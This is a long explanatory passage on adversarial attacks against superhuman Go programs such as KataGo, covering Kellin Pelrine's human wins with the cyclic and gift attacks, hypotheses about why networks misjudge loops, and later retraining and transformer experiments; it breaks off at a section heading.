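JBXKata005 is built on KataGo, so the reports are right about the family of program, but they are wrong about the version and the settings. *Human games* gives JBXKata005's server rank but not its number of visits, so nobody can place it on the scale that Wang and colleagues use for KataGo's strength. Pelrine beat a different opponent, with a known network and a known, very large search, in a single published game. The press combined the two results into a 93 per cent win rate against a strongly superhuman KataGo. Pelrine may well have been capable of that, but no published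 series shows it.

### How his play differed from the adversary's

Pelrine won two-thirds of his games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won only 6.1 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 against Pelrine, but the gap is large.

An experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and human attackers suggested why the adversary's attack might fail against other opponents, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. For most of the game, the victim is in no danger and does not detect the attacker's plan, so its main chance of escape is to disrupt the plan by accident. The attacker can prevent this by leaving few moves that would disrupt the plan, or by leaving many that this particular victim tends not to play. The commenter thinks training pushed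 the adversary towards the second method, which stops working against an opponent that tends to play different moves.

The team's review of ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo fits this account. In six of them, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the loop, because KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some stones or connecting to another group. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's moves in those games could have been attempts to save the loop, but also looked like routine moves by a player finishing a won game.

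The commenter also saw the adversary reach winning positions and then make mistakes that left it losing again, sometimes several times in one game. KataGo rarely punished those mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Human attackers almost always closed off every means of resistance once they were winning. They were worse at the earlier stage of building the trap without accidental interference, and most were far less reliable than the adversary because they had practised less. As they improved, they tended to choose moves that would work against any opponent.

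These are one observer's impressions, not backed by counts, but they suggest that the human version of the attack keeps the adversary's plan and relies on ordinary Go skill instead of the adversary's knowledge of KataGo's habits.

### Players outside the team

Wang and colleagues state that other people have independently used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (another Go program that learned by self-play) and FineArt (a strong Chinese program). The evidence is stronger for some of these programs than for others.

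Gleave and colleagues link to examples of one human win against Sai and one against FineArt, and to a video that teaches the method. The evidence for the human win over ELF OpenGo is the paper's statement, which gives neither the player's name nor the number of games. The same is true of the wins over Leela Zero by players outside the team, but Pelrine's own games against it are better evidence.

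There are several reports of humans beating KataGo. Tony Wang, commenting under the explainer on behalf of the team, said that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten various versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. That would match Pelrine's most striking result, but Wang didn't say how many games they played. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, used the exploit on video in April 2023 to beat one of the strongest programs. Sibicky had no part in the research, so his recorded game is good evidence that someone can learn the method from public material. According to Engadget, players had already been exploiting the flaw for several months when the Financial Times published its story.

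The evidence is weakest for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program. Wang's comment cites a Bilibili video in which Golaxy misjudges prepared positions that contain cyclic groups. He added that the team had not confirmed this, and that a program that misjudges such a position will not necessarily let an opponent reach it from an empty board. The evidence for FineArt was similarly limited in February 2023, until a human win against it turned up, and Golaxy may well be vulnerable too.

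All of these players benefited from the machine's discovery, because they took up the attack after the team had published it. Nobody recorded failed attempts, and people are more likely to post a win over a superhuman program than the losses that came before it. The reports therefore show that people other than Pelrine can beat several programs with the attack, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

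### How strong a player has to be

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He thought an intermediate-level player could use it, according to *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. But according to the explainer, "You personally probably can't," and the recipe is reliable only for someone with good basic Go skills.

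The best evidence for Pelrine's view is a report from a 5 kyu player on the Online Go Server (OGS), about ten ranks, or roughly ten handicap stones, below Pelrine. In the thread that RobertJasiek started, a Dutch player called gennan noted that the 5 kyu had reported a successful attempt about two months earlier, in late 2022. The original report appeared in an OGS thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, where one reply asked whether the player had tried it against more search visits, which suggests that KataGo was not searching much. Even without search, however, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and a 5 kyu would have no chance against it in ordinary play. The report is one player's account of a success and gives little information about how many tries it took.

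The adversary beat KataGo despite having a beginner's rating, so an attacker does not need to be good at Go in general. But this is only indirect evidence about humans. A human beginner could not simply take the adversary's place, because a human lacks its long training and its predictions of KataGo's replies, and has to make up for them with skill.

The recipe requires the attacker to judge whether a cramped inner group can live, build a wall that holds, and recognise when the loop can no longer escape. These are standard problems in Go, and players at about 5 kyu regularly solve simple versions of them. The program's blind spot makes them easier. In Pelrine's nine-stone game, for example, the bot missed several ways out of a faulty encirclement. Keeping up on the rest of the board may be the hardest part for a weak player, who could easily fall so far behind a superhuman program that capturing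 the loop no longer wins the game.

A player of Pelrine's strength can probably win most games against a vulnerable program after some study, and a much weaker player can probably win some, at least when the program searches little. Nobody has tested this properly by giving players of a range of ranks the same instructions and a fixed number of games, then counting every result. The difficulty also depends on the program. In 2024 Pelrine beat a KataGo network that had trained against the attack, but the network was playing without search, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the precision needed when the program searches more as difficult for humans to learn.

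### Whose win was it?

Most news reports mentioned the computer help, and some gave it most of the credit. Asia Economy attributed the victory largely to the program that had exposed KataGo's weaknesses. PC Gamer said Pelrine had "a bit of help".

The explainer argued that strong human players beat the strongest programs. In the discussion under it, one reader called this misleading, arguing that humans can execute a strategy that beats KataGo, but that a KataGo-style training run with a large compute budget found the strategy.

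The explainer's author replied that this is no different in principle from other preparation, because players win by knowing something their opponents don't, wherever they learned it. A chess player preparing to face Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings, the player would use it, and nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The same would be true if the move came from a friend or from a book Carlsen had not read.

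The critic was not fully persuaded, and doubted that a challenger could claim a win over Carlsen if they had queried a perfect simulator of him millions of times to train a program that found a way to beat him. This is a closer parallel to the KataGo project than an evening with a chess engine, because the adversary trained against a copy of KataGo, a kind of preparation that human opponents never have to face.

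Pelrine's wins are his own, because he chose every move himself and the rules of Go don't limit what a player may have studied. The wins are also evidence about the programs, since a program's weakness is the same whoever found it. But the objection is right about the discovery, because the argument from preparation cannot show that humans would have found the attack by themselves.

The comparison with a memorised refutation also understates what Pelrine did. An opening refutation is a sequence of moves, and it fails once the opponent departs from it. In a comment under the explainer, Wang contrasts the attack with earlier ways to beat strong programs consistently, which relied on specific sequences, for example replaying the key parts of a game that a bot had lost. The adversary program produced game records rather than a tactic described in words, and Pelrine and his colleagues had to find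 the pattern in those records and separate it from the adversary's many bad moves. Vice's description, that Pelrine "memorized the tactic suggested by the program", leaves out this work. Pelrine then used the tactic against Leela Zero, a program the adversary had never trained against.

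## Why the programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo's network can rate a surrounded loop as almost certain to survive when a club player can see that it is about to die. David Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the cause is how the network moves information across the board. Tests with edited positions give good evidence that the loop itself triggers the error, but nobody has traced the error step by step inside the network.

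### Counting liberties from stone to stone

KataGo's network is convolutional. It keeps a list of numbers for each point on the board, and each layer recalculates them from the previous numbers at that point and the points right next to it. Information about a particular stone therefore spreads one point per layer. KataGo also uses summaries of the whole board, but these do not record which stones belong together.

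To judge whether a large group is safe, the network needs to estimate how many liberties the group has along its whole length. Wu suggests that the network learns a simple method of passing counts from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts also travel in the opposite direction, so each stone can combine the counts from both sides.

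For a line of stones, let $l_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_i(t)$ be the count that it passes to the right after $t$ layers. Then

$$m_i(t) = m_{i-1}(t-1) + l_i$$

The stone at the left end receives nothing from its left, so the counts stop growing once they have passed along the whole line. The method also works for a branching group, as long as each stone passes to each neighbour only what it received from its other neighbours, because every liberty then reaches every stone by exactly one route.

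In a loop, the counts have nowhere to stop. Suppose, for simplicity, that a ring of ten stones has five liberties, each touching a different stone. If the ring is cut open, the clockwise count starts at zero on one side of the cut and reaches five on the other. If the ring is closed, every stone holds a clockwise count of five after ten layers. That number doesn't record where the count began, so later layers add the same liberties again. The count is ten after twenty layers and fifteen after thirty, although the ring still has only five liberties.

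The KataGo network Latest has 40 blocks of layers, so a count can travel at least twice around a loop of 20 stones. To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, or which parts of the loop a count had passed through. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

KataGo's input already includes liberty counts, which an ordinary hand-written algorithm computes. Wang and colleagues explain that this feature reduces an older problem, in which programs failed to notice that they could capture a very large group. It is not obvious why a network that receives the count would need to add up liberties itself.

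Wu's later comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the program Leela Zero, suggest an answer. He expects a network to track what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if one liberty is an eye and the opponent cannot safely fill the other without first connecting some stones. The number can also depend on a ko, or on which enemy group the fight is against. The input does not include this number, so the network has to compute it.

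Wu thinks the network miscounts eyes in the same way, and that this error would be easier to study. If the network carries a partial eye count around a loop more than once, the group may appear to have the two eyes it needs to live. In training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them, so the network would predict survival with great confidence. A large liberty count is a less reliable sign of survival, because if the loop has no eyes and all the groups around it are permanently safe, extra liberties only delay the capture.

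### Why training leaves the error in place

Some loops cause no trouble, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye. These rings are so small that a few layers can cover the whole shape, and they appear constantly in training. Wu is concerned with large loops that are not already safe for another reason. He estimates that they occur in less than 0.1 per cent of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

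A simple count therefore works in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so training does little to replace it. Wu was over 70 per cent confident that the general explanation, a convolutional network combined with scarce examples, is broadly right, but he allowed that the details of the counting might be wrong.

The frequency is Wu's expert estimate, not a count of games, but he had some indirect evidence for it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of training games to start from positions with large loops. Within two months, the network's predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically. Wu reasoned that loops must have been much rarer before, or the network would already have learned from them. He put the added share at a few tenths of a per cent in one discussion and at roughly 0.08 per cent in a message that Wang and colleagues quote. The inference is loose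 with either figure, because he had chosen the new positions by hand to be instructive, and they may have taught the network more than the same number of natural examples would.

The adversary is another reason to think that the scarcity of examples matters. It uses a smaller version of the same kind of convolutional network as KataGo, yet it judges loops well enough to capture them repeatedly. A convolutional network can therefore learn a good deal about loops when its training games are full of them. Still, Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the adversary's failures to finish off a loop come from the same misjudgement as KataGo's.

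### Breaking the loop

If the loop causes the error, removing the loop while keeping everything else should correct it. Wu tried this on many positions that KataGo misjudged, editing the surrounding group so that it no longer connected back to itself but still enclosed the inner group just as firmly. The misjudgement disappeared, whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

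One objection to Wu's hypothesis was that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems where liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that these successes support his hypothesis, because the program fails when a large loop is present and succeeds otherwise.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits with tighter controls. They built one position by hand so that swapping the colours of marked stones either completes or breaks the loop. The swap does not change the score, the liberty counts, the best moves or which groups live, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. The team also changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a human game against KataGo. This altered the score by at most one point, but the evaluation again changed greatly.

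These edits give good experimental evidence that the loop causes the misjudgement. In Wu's edited positions the surrounding group stays about as large but the error disappears, so the group's connection back to itself must matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes KataGo's confusion to circular patterns covering much of the board and requiring a global understanding. Large groups may well be harder for the network in general, but the edits count against an explanation based on size alone.

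The edits do not show how the network goes wrong once the loop is there. It might count liberties twice, count eyes twice, or use another rule that fails on loops. The loop also need not be closed. In the adversary's typical win against a KataGo victim with 1,600 visits, the victim misjudged its group while one stone of the loop was still missing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably treats such a near-loop as complete. That would be reasonable in ordinary Go, where players often regard two groups as connected before the connecting stone is played, but the toy example does not include such unfinished connections.

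### Traces inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces. A layer of Latest has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The team compared Latest with four earlier and four later versions of the network. The two most recent versions had trained on some positions with loops.

On a position with a loop, all the versions behaved similarly up to about layer 11. The most recent version, Latest, then gradually diverged, and the difference became especially large around layers 21 and 22. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, the clearest of which the team labels M4 and K15. The same channels stood out when the team ran only Latest and compared a position containing a loop with its edited copy. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the near-loop was already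 broken and the edit was irrelevant.

These channels respond to loops, but Wang and colleagues caution that they may not be the root cause, because differences appear in earlier layers too. The channels might instead reflect the result of the miscount. A liberty count for one group should show up mainly on that group's stones, but these channels change over the whole board, as an overall judgement of who is winning would. Such a judgement would also differ between two positions that the network evaluates very differently.

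Two other observations fit this reading. The sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, as it would if they measured the advantage of the player to move. The difference is also fainter in a pair where the loop is alive and its owner is winning with or without the edit. The team attributes the fainter difference to the group being safe regardless of the illusion that the loop creates. The published comparisons do not show which explanation is right.

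A stronger test would be activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical positions, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match the first run. If copying M4 and K15 from the broken loop into the run with the intact loop corrected KataGo's evaluation, that would show at least that those channels carry the error towards the output. To confirm Wu's mechanism, someone would also have to find counts that grow as they travel around the loop.

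*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used patching to study how Leela Zero judges ladders, which are long forced chases across the board. It found that one channel early in the network was overwhelmingly important. The study used Leela Zero because KataGo's hand-made inputs already include much of the answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied patching to a chess network, pairing real puzzle positions with altered ones, such as positions with a pawn added or removed. It concludes that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied patching to loops in Go, though the edited pairs are the kind of material such a test needs.

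### The same error in other programs

Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on selected positions with loops. All three misjudged these positions badly, as KataGo did. Different groups had trained the programs separately, so an accident in KataGo's training cannot explain the errors.

The adversary won far fewer games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against KataGo. Wu attributes this to differences in how the programs play earlier in the game, since he saw no sign that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo evaluate loops any better. In his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, he suggests that a program that puts more weight on maximising its score may be easier to exploit, because it leaves more of the attacker's moves unanswered to take points elsewhere. This gives the attacker several moves in a row around the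 loop.

The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* likewise argues that a shared cause is more likely than a separate weakness in each program, and notes that all the vulnerable programs it lists use convolutional networks. But those programs also learned mostly from games in which large loops are rare, so the weakness could come from the network design, the training games or both. The team later trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, and it was vulnerable too. Passing counts between neighbouring points therefore cannot be the only way the weakness arises, though it may still be how it arises in KataGo.

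### Why search does not rescue the victim

The same network evaluates every position in the search tree, so the search also overrates the loop until a line of play reaches the capture. Averaging thousands of these values doesn't remove an error they all share. If the network rates the loop as safe, it also rates a defensive move as a wasted turn, so the search explores that move very little.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo, the victim, typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before it settles. The adversary's estimates of its chances change more slowly and are less confident.

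Win counts at different search settings are an imperfect measure of how much search helps. More search makes the victim's replies harder for the adversary to predict, and it could make the victim less likely to form loops. Wang and colleagues compare this with a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which are poisonous. To avoid the problem, Pelrine selected ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at the last moment when it could still have won. The team then increased the search and checked whether KataGo ranked a correct move first.

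The team did the same with six traps in which only three moves separated the decisive mistake from the capture.

| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Search clearly helps in these positions, but solving eight out of ten took more than 300 times as many visits as KataGo had used in the games. The one short trap that remained unsolved at 500,000 visits was still unsolved at one million, and KataGo found the right move at 2.5 million. A person who sees that the loop is in danger can consider defending it without searching nearly as much.

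These positions came from an unfinished version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims using at most 256 visits. The finished version set longer traps, averaging 8.36 moves-to-capture, up from 6.36, in the team's comparison of 25 wins by each version. Six of the unfinished version's wins had a count of three, while none of the finished version's had a count below five.

Looking two moves further ahead greatly increases the number of positions a program must search. If it examined ten possibilities at every turn, it would need to search about a million positions to look six moves ahead and a hundred million to look eight. KataGo searches much more selectively than this, but it uses its network to decide which moves to ignore, and the network misjudges these positions.

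Part of the increase in moves-to-capture may come from selection, because a victim that searches deeply will escape the shorter traps and lose to the longer ones. Wang and colleagues think this effect cannot be substantial, since the adversary still won 76.7 per cent of its games, but it could be larger than they suggest. If trap lengths followed a bell curve and the victim escaped exactly the shortest 23 per cent, the remaining traps would average about 1.1 moves longer than the full set, which is more than half of the observed difference. That is an extreme case, because the adversary also lost games for other reasons. The adversary probably did learn to set deeper traps, but how much deeper is uncertain.

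Even a billion visits, around a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments, solved none of the five positions that the team tried at that setting. These positions were bound to be harder than average, since a million visits had already failed in them. Still, the result shows that some of these traps can't be solved by any search that a player could practically run.

### From a readable attack to the kind of flaw

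A person can carry out the cyclic attack from memory, so the same short procedure must work in many positions, and the program must make related errors in all of them. The procedure also works on programs trained by different groups, so the errors cannot depend on one network's particular weights.

The cyclic attack works against varied replies and with loops in different parts of the board, which suggests that the program lacks a general method for judging loops. The edited positions support the same conclusion without relying on any human player. A fixed losing sequence would be much weaker evidence, because it may reveal nothing about how the program plays elsewhere.

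By contrast, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions in which adding one or two meaningless stones makes a strong program blunder. They used KataGo with 800 simulations, a measure of search similar to visits, to identify meaningless stones. These had to lie inside one player's territory and change the estimated chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass. An example counted only if the program under test judged the original position correctly and the altered one badly.

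The researchers worked backwards through complete games, with an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game. An attack on a game succeeded if at least one of these positions fooled the program. In all 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the attack found a position in which KataGo without search would give up at least 50 percentage points of its winning chances. With 50 simulations, KataGo still failed in 13 of them. The result shows that such positions exist in most games, but not that two random stones are likely to fool the program.

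People could easily recognise many of these mistakes. Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan. After a short look, the amateurs agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. Given the correct move as a hint, they could tell that all the program's new moves were wrong when it played without search. With search, the figure fell to 70 per cent, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

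Yet a person could not use this attack in a game. The mistake is easy to see once it has happened, but players have no rule for finding the two stones that will cause it, and Lan and colleagues had no way to steer a game into such a position. Wang and colleagues add that the altered move history makes it look as though KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. In a real game, an opponent could not make KataGo play that move.

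People can therefore understand a program's mistake without being able to exploit it, which also requires knowing what triggers the mistake and how to bring it about. Even an attack that people cannot use may come from a flaw that they can describe. Added stones, like the cyclic attack, can expose a general flaw and not just a weakness in one particular network. Lan and colleagues found that in many of their examples, the programs relied too heavily on the location of the last move. When the researchers averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of the two-stone attack against KataGo without search fell from 100 to 89 per cent, and that of the one-stone attack from 84 to 58 per cent.

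The pass attack is even easier to describe than the cyclic attack, and it also worked from many positions. But a small amount of search usually defeated it, and it depended on KataGo passing too soon under computer scoring. An attack that is easy to describe and repeat is therefore good evidence of a systematic error, but more evidence is needed to show that the error comes from a missing Go concept.

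Even for loops, "missing concept" may be too simple a description of the fault. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the team's later attempts to defend KataGo, Wu points out that a loop can produce many kinds of fight. The loop may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and it may have a big eye, a small one or none. The inner group may be alive, dead or undecided, and there may be another loop inside the first. Each combination can require different play.

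Wu thinks the network learns ordinary fights from many examples but generalises too little from them to fights that involve loops. The program would then have many separate gaps in what a person sees as one idea. In his view, each adversary settles on one or two of these gaps more or less arbitrarily, because it has little reason to look for others once it is winning. Either a single counting error or a collection of gaps could produce the attack that Pelrine used. Correcting a single error should help with all loops, but separate gaps would have to be closed case by case.

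### Only readable attacks spread among people

The cyclic attack also does not show that flaws in superhuman programs are usually simple enough for people to use, because people can only copy attacks they understand. If a program had a hundred serious weaknesses and a person could learn to exploit only five of them, every attack that spread among human players would be simple enough to use, even though the other 95 weaknesses were not.

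The adversary's training produced some attacks that would never have spread. Its early tactical tricks followed no consistent strategy, and its next method almost never worked against a victim that used search. A player who saw only the final version would be misled about what the training had found earlier. Lan and colleagues found another large class of positions where the programs fail, but human opponents have no practical way to exploit them.

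This selection effect does not weaken the argument about the cyclic flaw, because the attack works in many positions and against several programs, and breaking the loop removes the misjudgement. It only prevents generalising from this flaw to others a program may have.

Attacks that win reliably may be easier for people to understand than flaws in general. An adversary that has to beat a searching opponent in thousands of games cannot depend on one exact position, because the opponent's moves vary. Training therefore rewards patterns that work repeatedly, and those are easier to describe than isolated accidents. A pattern could still be too complicated for a person to recognise or apply, and researchers have trained too few adversaries against strong Go programs to estimate how often patterns are that complicated.

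## Human attempts against retrained and redesigned programs

How well training on loops fixes KataGo's weakness should depend on whether that weakness is one counting error or many separate gaps. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers and members of the team behind the original attack have retrained the program, tried a different type of network, and attacked the new versions. Kellin Pelrine then tried several of the new attacks by hand, with mixed success.

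### KataGo's practice positions

KataGo begins about 14 per cent of its self-play games from prepared positions that it would rarely reach from an empty board. In December 2022, Wu added hand-written positions with loops, modelled on the cyclic adversary's games, and about 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from them. According to Tseng and colleagues, Go players online then found other configurations of loops, and the developers added those too, until the share reached a few tenths of a per cent. These players found variations of the attack but did not rediscover it, since they already knew of it.

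The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. It never beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained this way for a full year.

Beating a fixed attacker is a low standard, because a real attacker can adapt. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network in two ways. They trained the May 2023 attacker for several more months, switching to newer KataGo networks as the developers released them. This "continuous" adversary still captured loops, and it won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. They also trained an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on loops, to look for a new attack. This produced the gift attack,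 which involves no loop and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the network of May 2024, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary won none of more than 200 games at 512 visits. The team then trained another adversary, again starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. They named it the big adversary because it gets the victim to form an unusually large, oblong loop. Its extra training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 per cent of the computation used to train its victim, or 9 per cent counting the training it inherited. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

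### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Loops made up only a tiny share of KataGo's training, and people chose the positions. Tseng and colleagues also tested training with a much larger share. They started with the 2022 network Latest as the victim and the original adversary as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well.

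With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. With 256 visits, the victims soon won more than 95 per cent of these games, but rarely all of them, even though the adversaries were poor players. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59 per cent of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. At 4,096 visits, that victim was only about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest, so it was still far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

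All nine adversaries captured loops. They differed mainly in the group inside the loop, which was small and alive in one round, very large in the next, and later contained ko fights or formed a small diamond. A person can defend against all of them by capturing the inner group before the loop dies, but each variation was largely a new problem for the networks, as Wu's account of separate gaps predicts. The results do not rule out a single counting error, however, since training might leave the error in place and teach the network exceptions for particular shapes.

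The nine rounds did give some protection. The team trained two more adversaries against the final victim without the intermediate victims. These adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. More training might have improved them, since the original adversary also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it abruptly learned to beat deep search.

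Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days, compared with 280 for defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, if researchers can find attacks with less computation. They describe no human games against the nine-round network, so it is unclear whether a person could exploit it.

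### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

A vision transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and each layer can combine information from any of them, so it does not have to pass liberty counts between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch through self-play, closely following KataGo's training method but without its prepared positions.

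They estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached on goratings.org. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974. They also ran a version that splits its search across 64 parallel threads, which is faster but slightly weaker, at about 3,848. This version reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals, losing the other to Ryan Li after a difficult opening pattern.

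The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, an adapted version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, so the weakness does not require convolution.

The adapted adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards. If the problem were that sixteen layers are too few to judge a loop across a whole board, the transformer should do much better on small boards. The team also built an 11-by-11 position that contains a loop and that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. At 2,048 visits, the estimate for the intact loop was 6.5 per cent, so more search corrected this particular error. The team does not rule out that a much deeper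 transformer might cope.

As the transformer trained longer and grew stronger at ordinary Go, it lost more often to the original adversary. So did a small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, which is weak evidence that transformers are slightly more robust. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some wrong. The main remaining suspected causes of the vulnerability are self-play and deep learning in general.

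### Pelrine's results beside the machine's

Pelrine studied the adversaries' games and then played without help, as he had in 2023.

| Attack | Adversary's win rate | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 visits | 1 win against the same network at 1 visit; several failures at 256 and 512 |
| Continuous cyclic | 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits | 1 win against the same network at 512 visits, after more than 20 attempts |
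| Big cyclic | 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits | 1 win against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt |
| Cyclic, against the transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits with one search thread | 1 win at 65,536 visits with 64 threads; number of attempts not given |

Each human win proves that a person can win with the attack at that setting, but it does not establish a win rate. If Pelrine had the same chance of winning every game with the big attack and stopped at his first win, winning on the third attempt gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 84 per cent for that chance. Needing more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack suggests a chance below about 17 per cent. The published record does not support even a rough estimate for the transformer.

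The opponents also differed in strength. Pelrine won at 512 and 4,096 visits, well above the 64 at which the December 2023 network becomes superhuman. At one visit, the network is not clearly superhuman. The older network, Latest, plays like a weak professional without search. The newer one is probably somewhat stronger, but nobody has shown that it beats the best humans without search. Pelrine beat the 64-thread version of the transformer, which is about as strong as a top professional, while the adversary's 78 per cent win rate was against the stronger single-threaded version.

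### How the gift attack uses superko

The gift attack revives a dead group by getting the victim to give it a second eye. For example, suppose an attacker's group has one eye and, elsewhere at its edge, there are three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C. The attacker's stones enclose A and B, and the victim's stones surround C. A and C are empty, but the victim has a stone on B, which prevents an eye there.

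1. The victim plays at A for no good reason. Its two stones now share a single liberty, at C.
2. The attacker plays at C and captures both stones.
3. The attacker's stone at C has only one liberty, at B. The victim could capture it by playing there, but this would leave a single stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before the gift. Positional superko forbids the move.
4. The victim has to play elsewhere. The attacker connects at B, and A becomes the second eye.

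Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". Situational superko would allow the recapture, because the board position would repeat but with the other player to move. Even then, the victim would gain nothing from the exchange. KataGo trains with superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid, so the mistake is not due to missing information about the rule.

In a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo, using 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that offering stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did this at move 344, made a similar offer on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

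The adversary used 600 visits in these tests, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but the extra search does not fully explain its wins. It still won more than half its games with only 64 visits.

### Why Pelrine could not scale it up

In March 2024 Pelrine used the gift attack to beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search. He prepared three groups that could receive gifts, and he pushed into Black's territory so that reviving a group would change the score by a lot. He also kept his position solid, because a threat elsewhere would let KataGo escape the superko ban, as in an ordinary ko. When KataGo offered two stones at move 177, Pelrine declined because KataGo could have threatened four of his stones in reply. KataGo made further gifts at moves 193 and 215. The gift at move 215 revived Pelrine's largest dead group, and KataGo soon resigned.

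He could easily induce the mistake at this setting. It was harder to keep the game close enough for the gifts to decide it, and some earlier attempts had failed because he was too far behind. At 256 and 512 visits, he could still prepare the groups and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo did not make the mistake.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a reason. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but must not search far enough there to see the punishment, which comes only a few moves later. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play those instead. If there are none, its search will predict that the attacker stays and takes the two stones, and will then find that the group lives. The attacker therefore needs KataGo to judge the rest of the board neither too valuable nor too quiet, and the acceptable range narrows as KataGo searches more.

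A cyclic attack does not require this balance. The attacker can give the groups around the loop more liberties, so that the victim has to search further ahead to find the danger, and the attack works better the less the victim searches near the loop. A player can judge these things by looking at the board, but cannot tell from it how KataGo divides its search among distant moves. The gift adversary can estimate this by running KataGo's network, but its win rate also falls steeply beyond 1,024 visits.

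A person can therefore understand an attack, set up every visible part of it, and still fail to carry it out. Pelrine could reach the position but could not get KataGo to make the mistake, whereas in Lan and colleagues' examples a person could recognise the mistake but had no way to reach the position.

This explanation fits the failed games, but nobody has tested it directly. The number of failures is also unknown, and a player who won one game in ten would still lose five in a row more often than not. The explanation could be tested by letting Pelrine see KataGo's evaluations while he plays. If he then won at 512 visits, the missing information was probably the obstacle.

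### The continuous attack and its disguised threat

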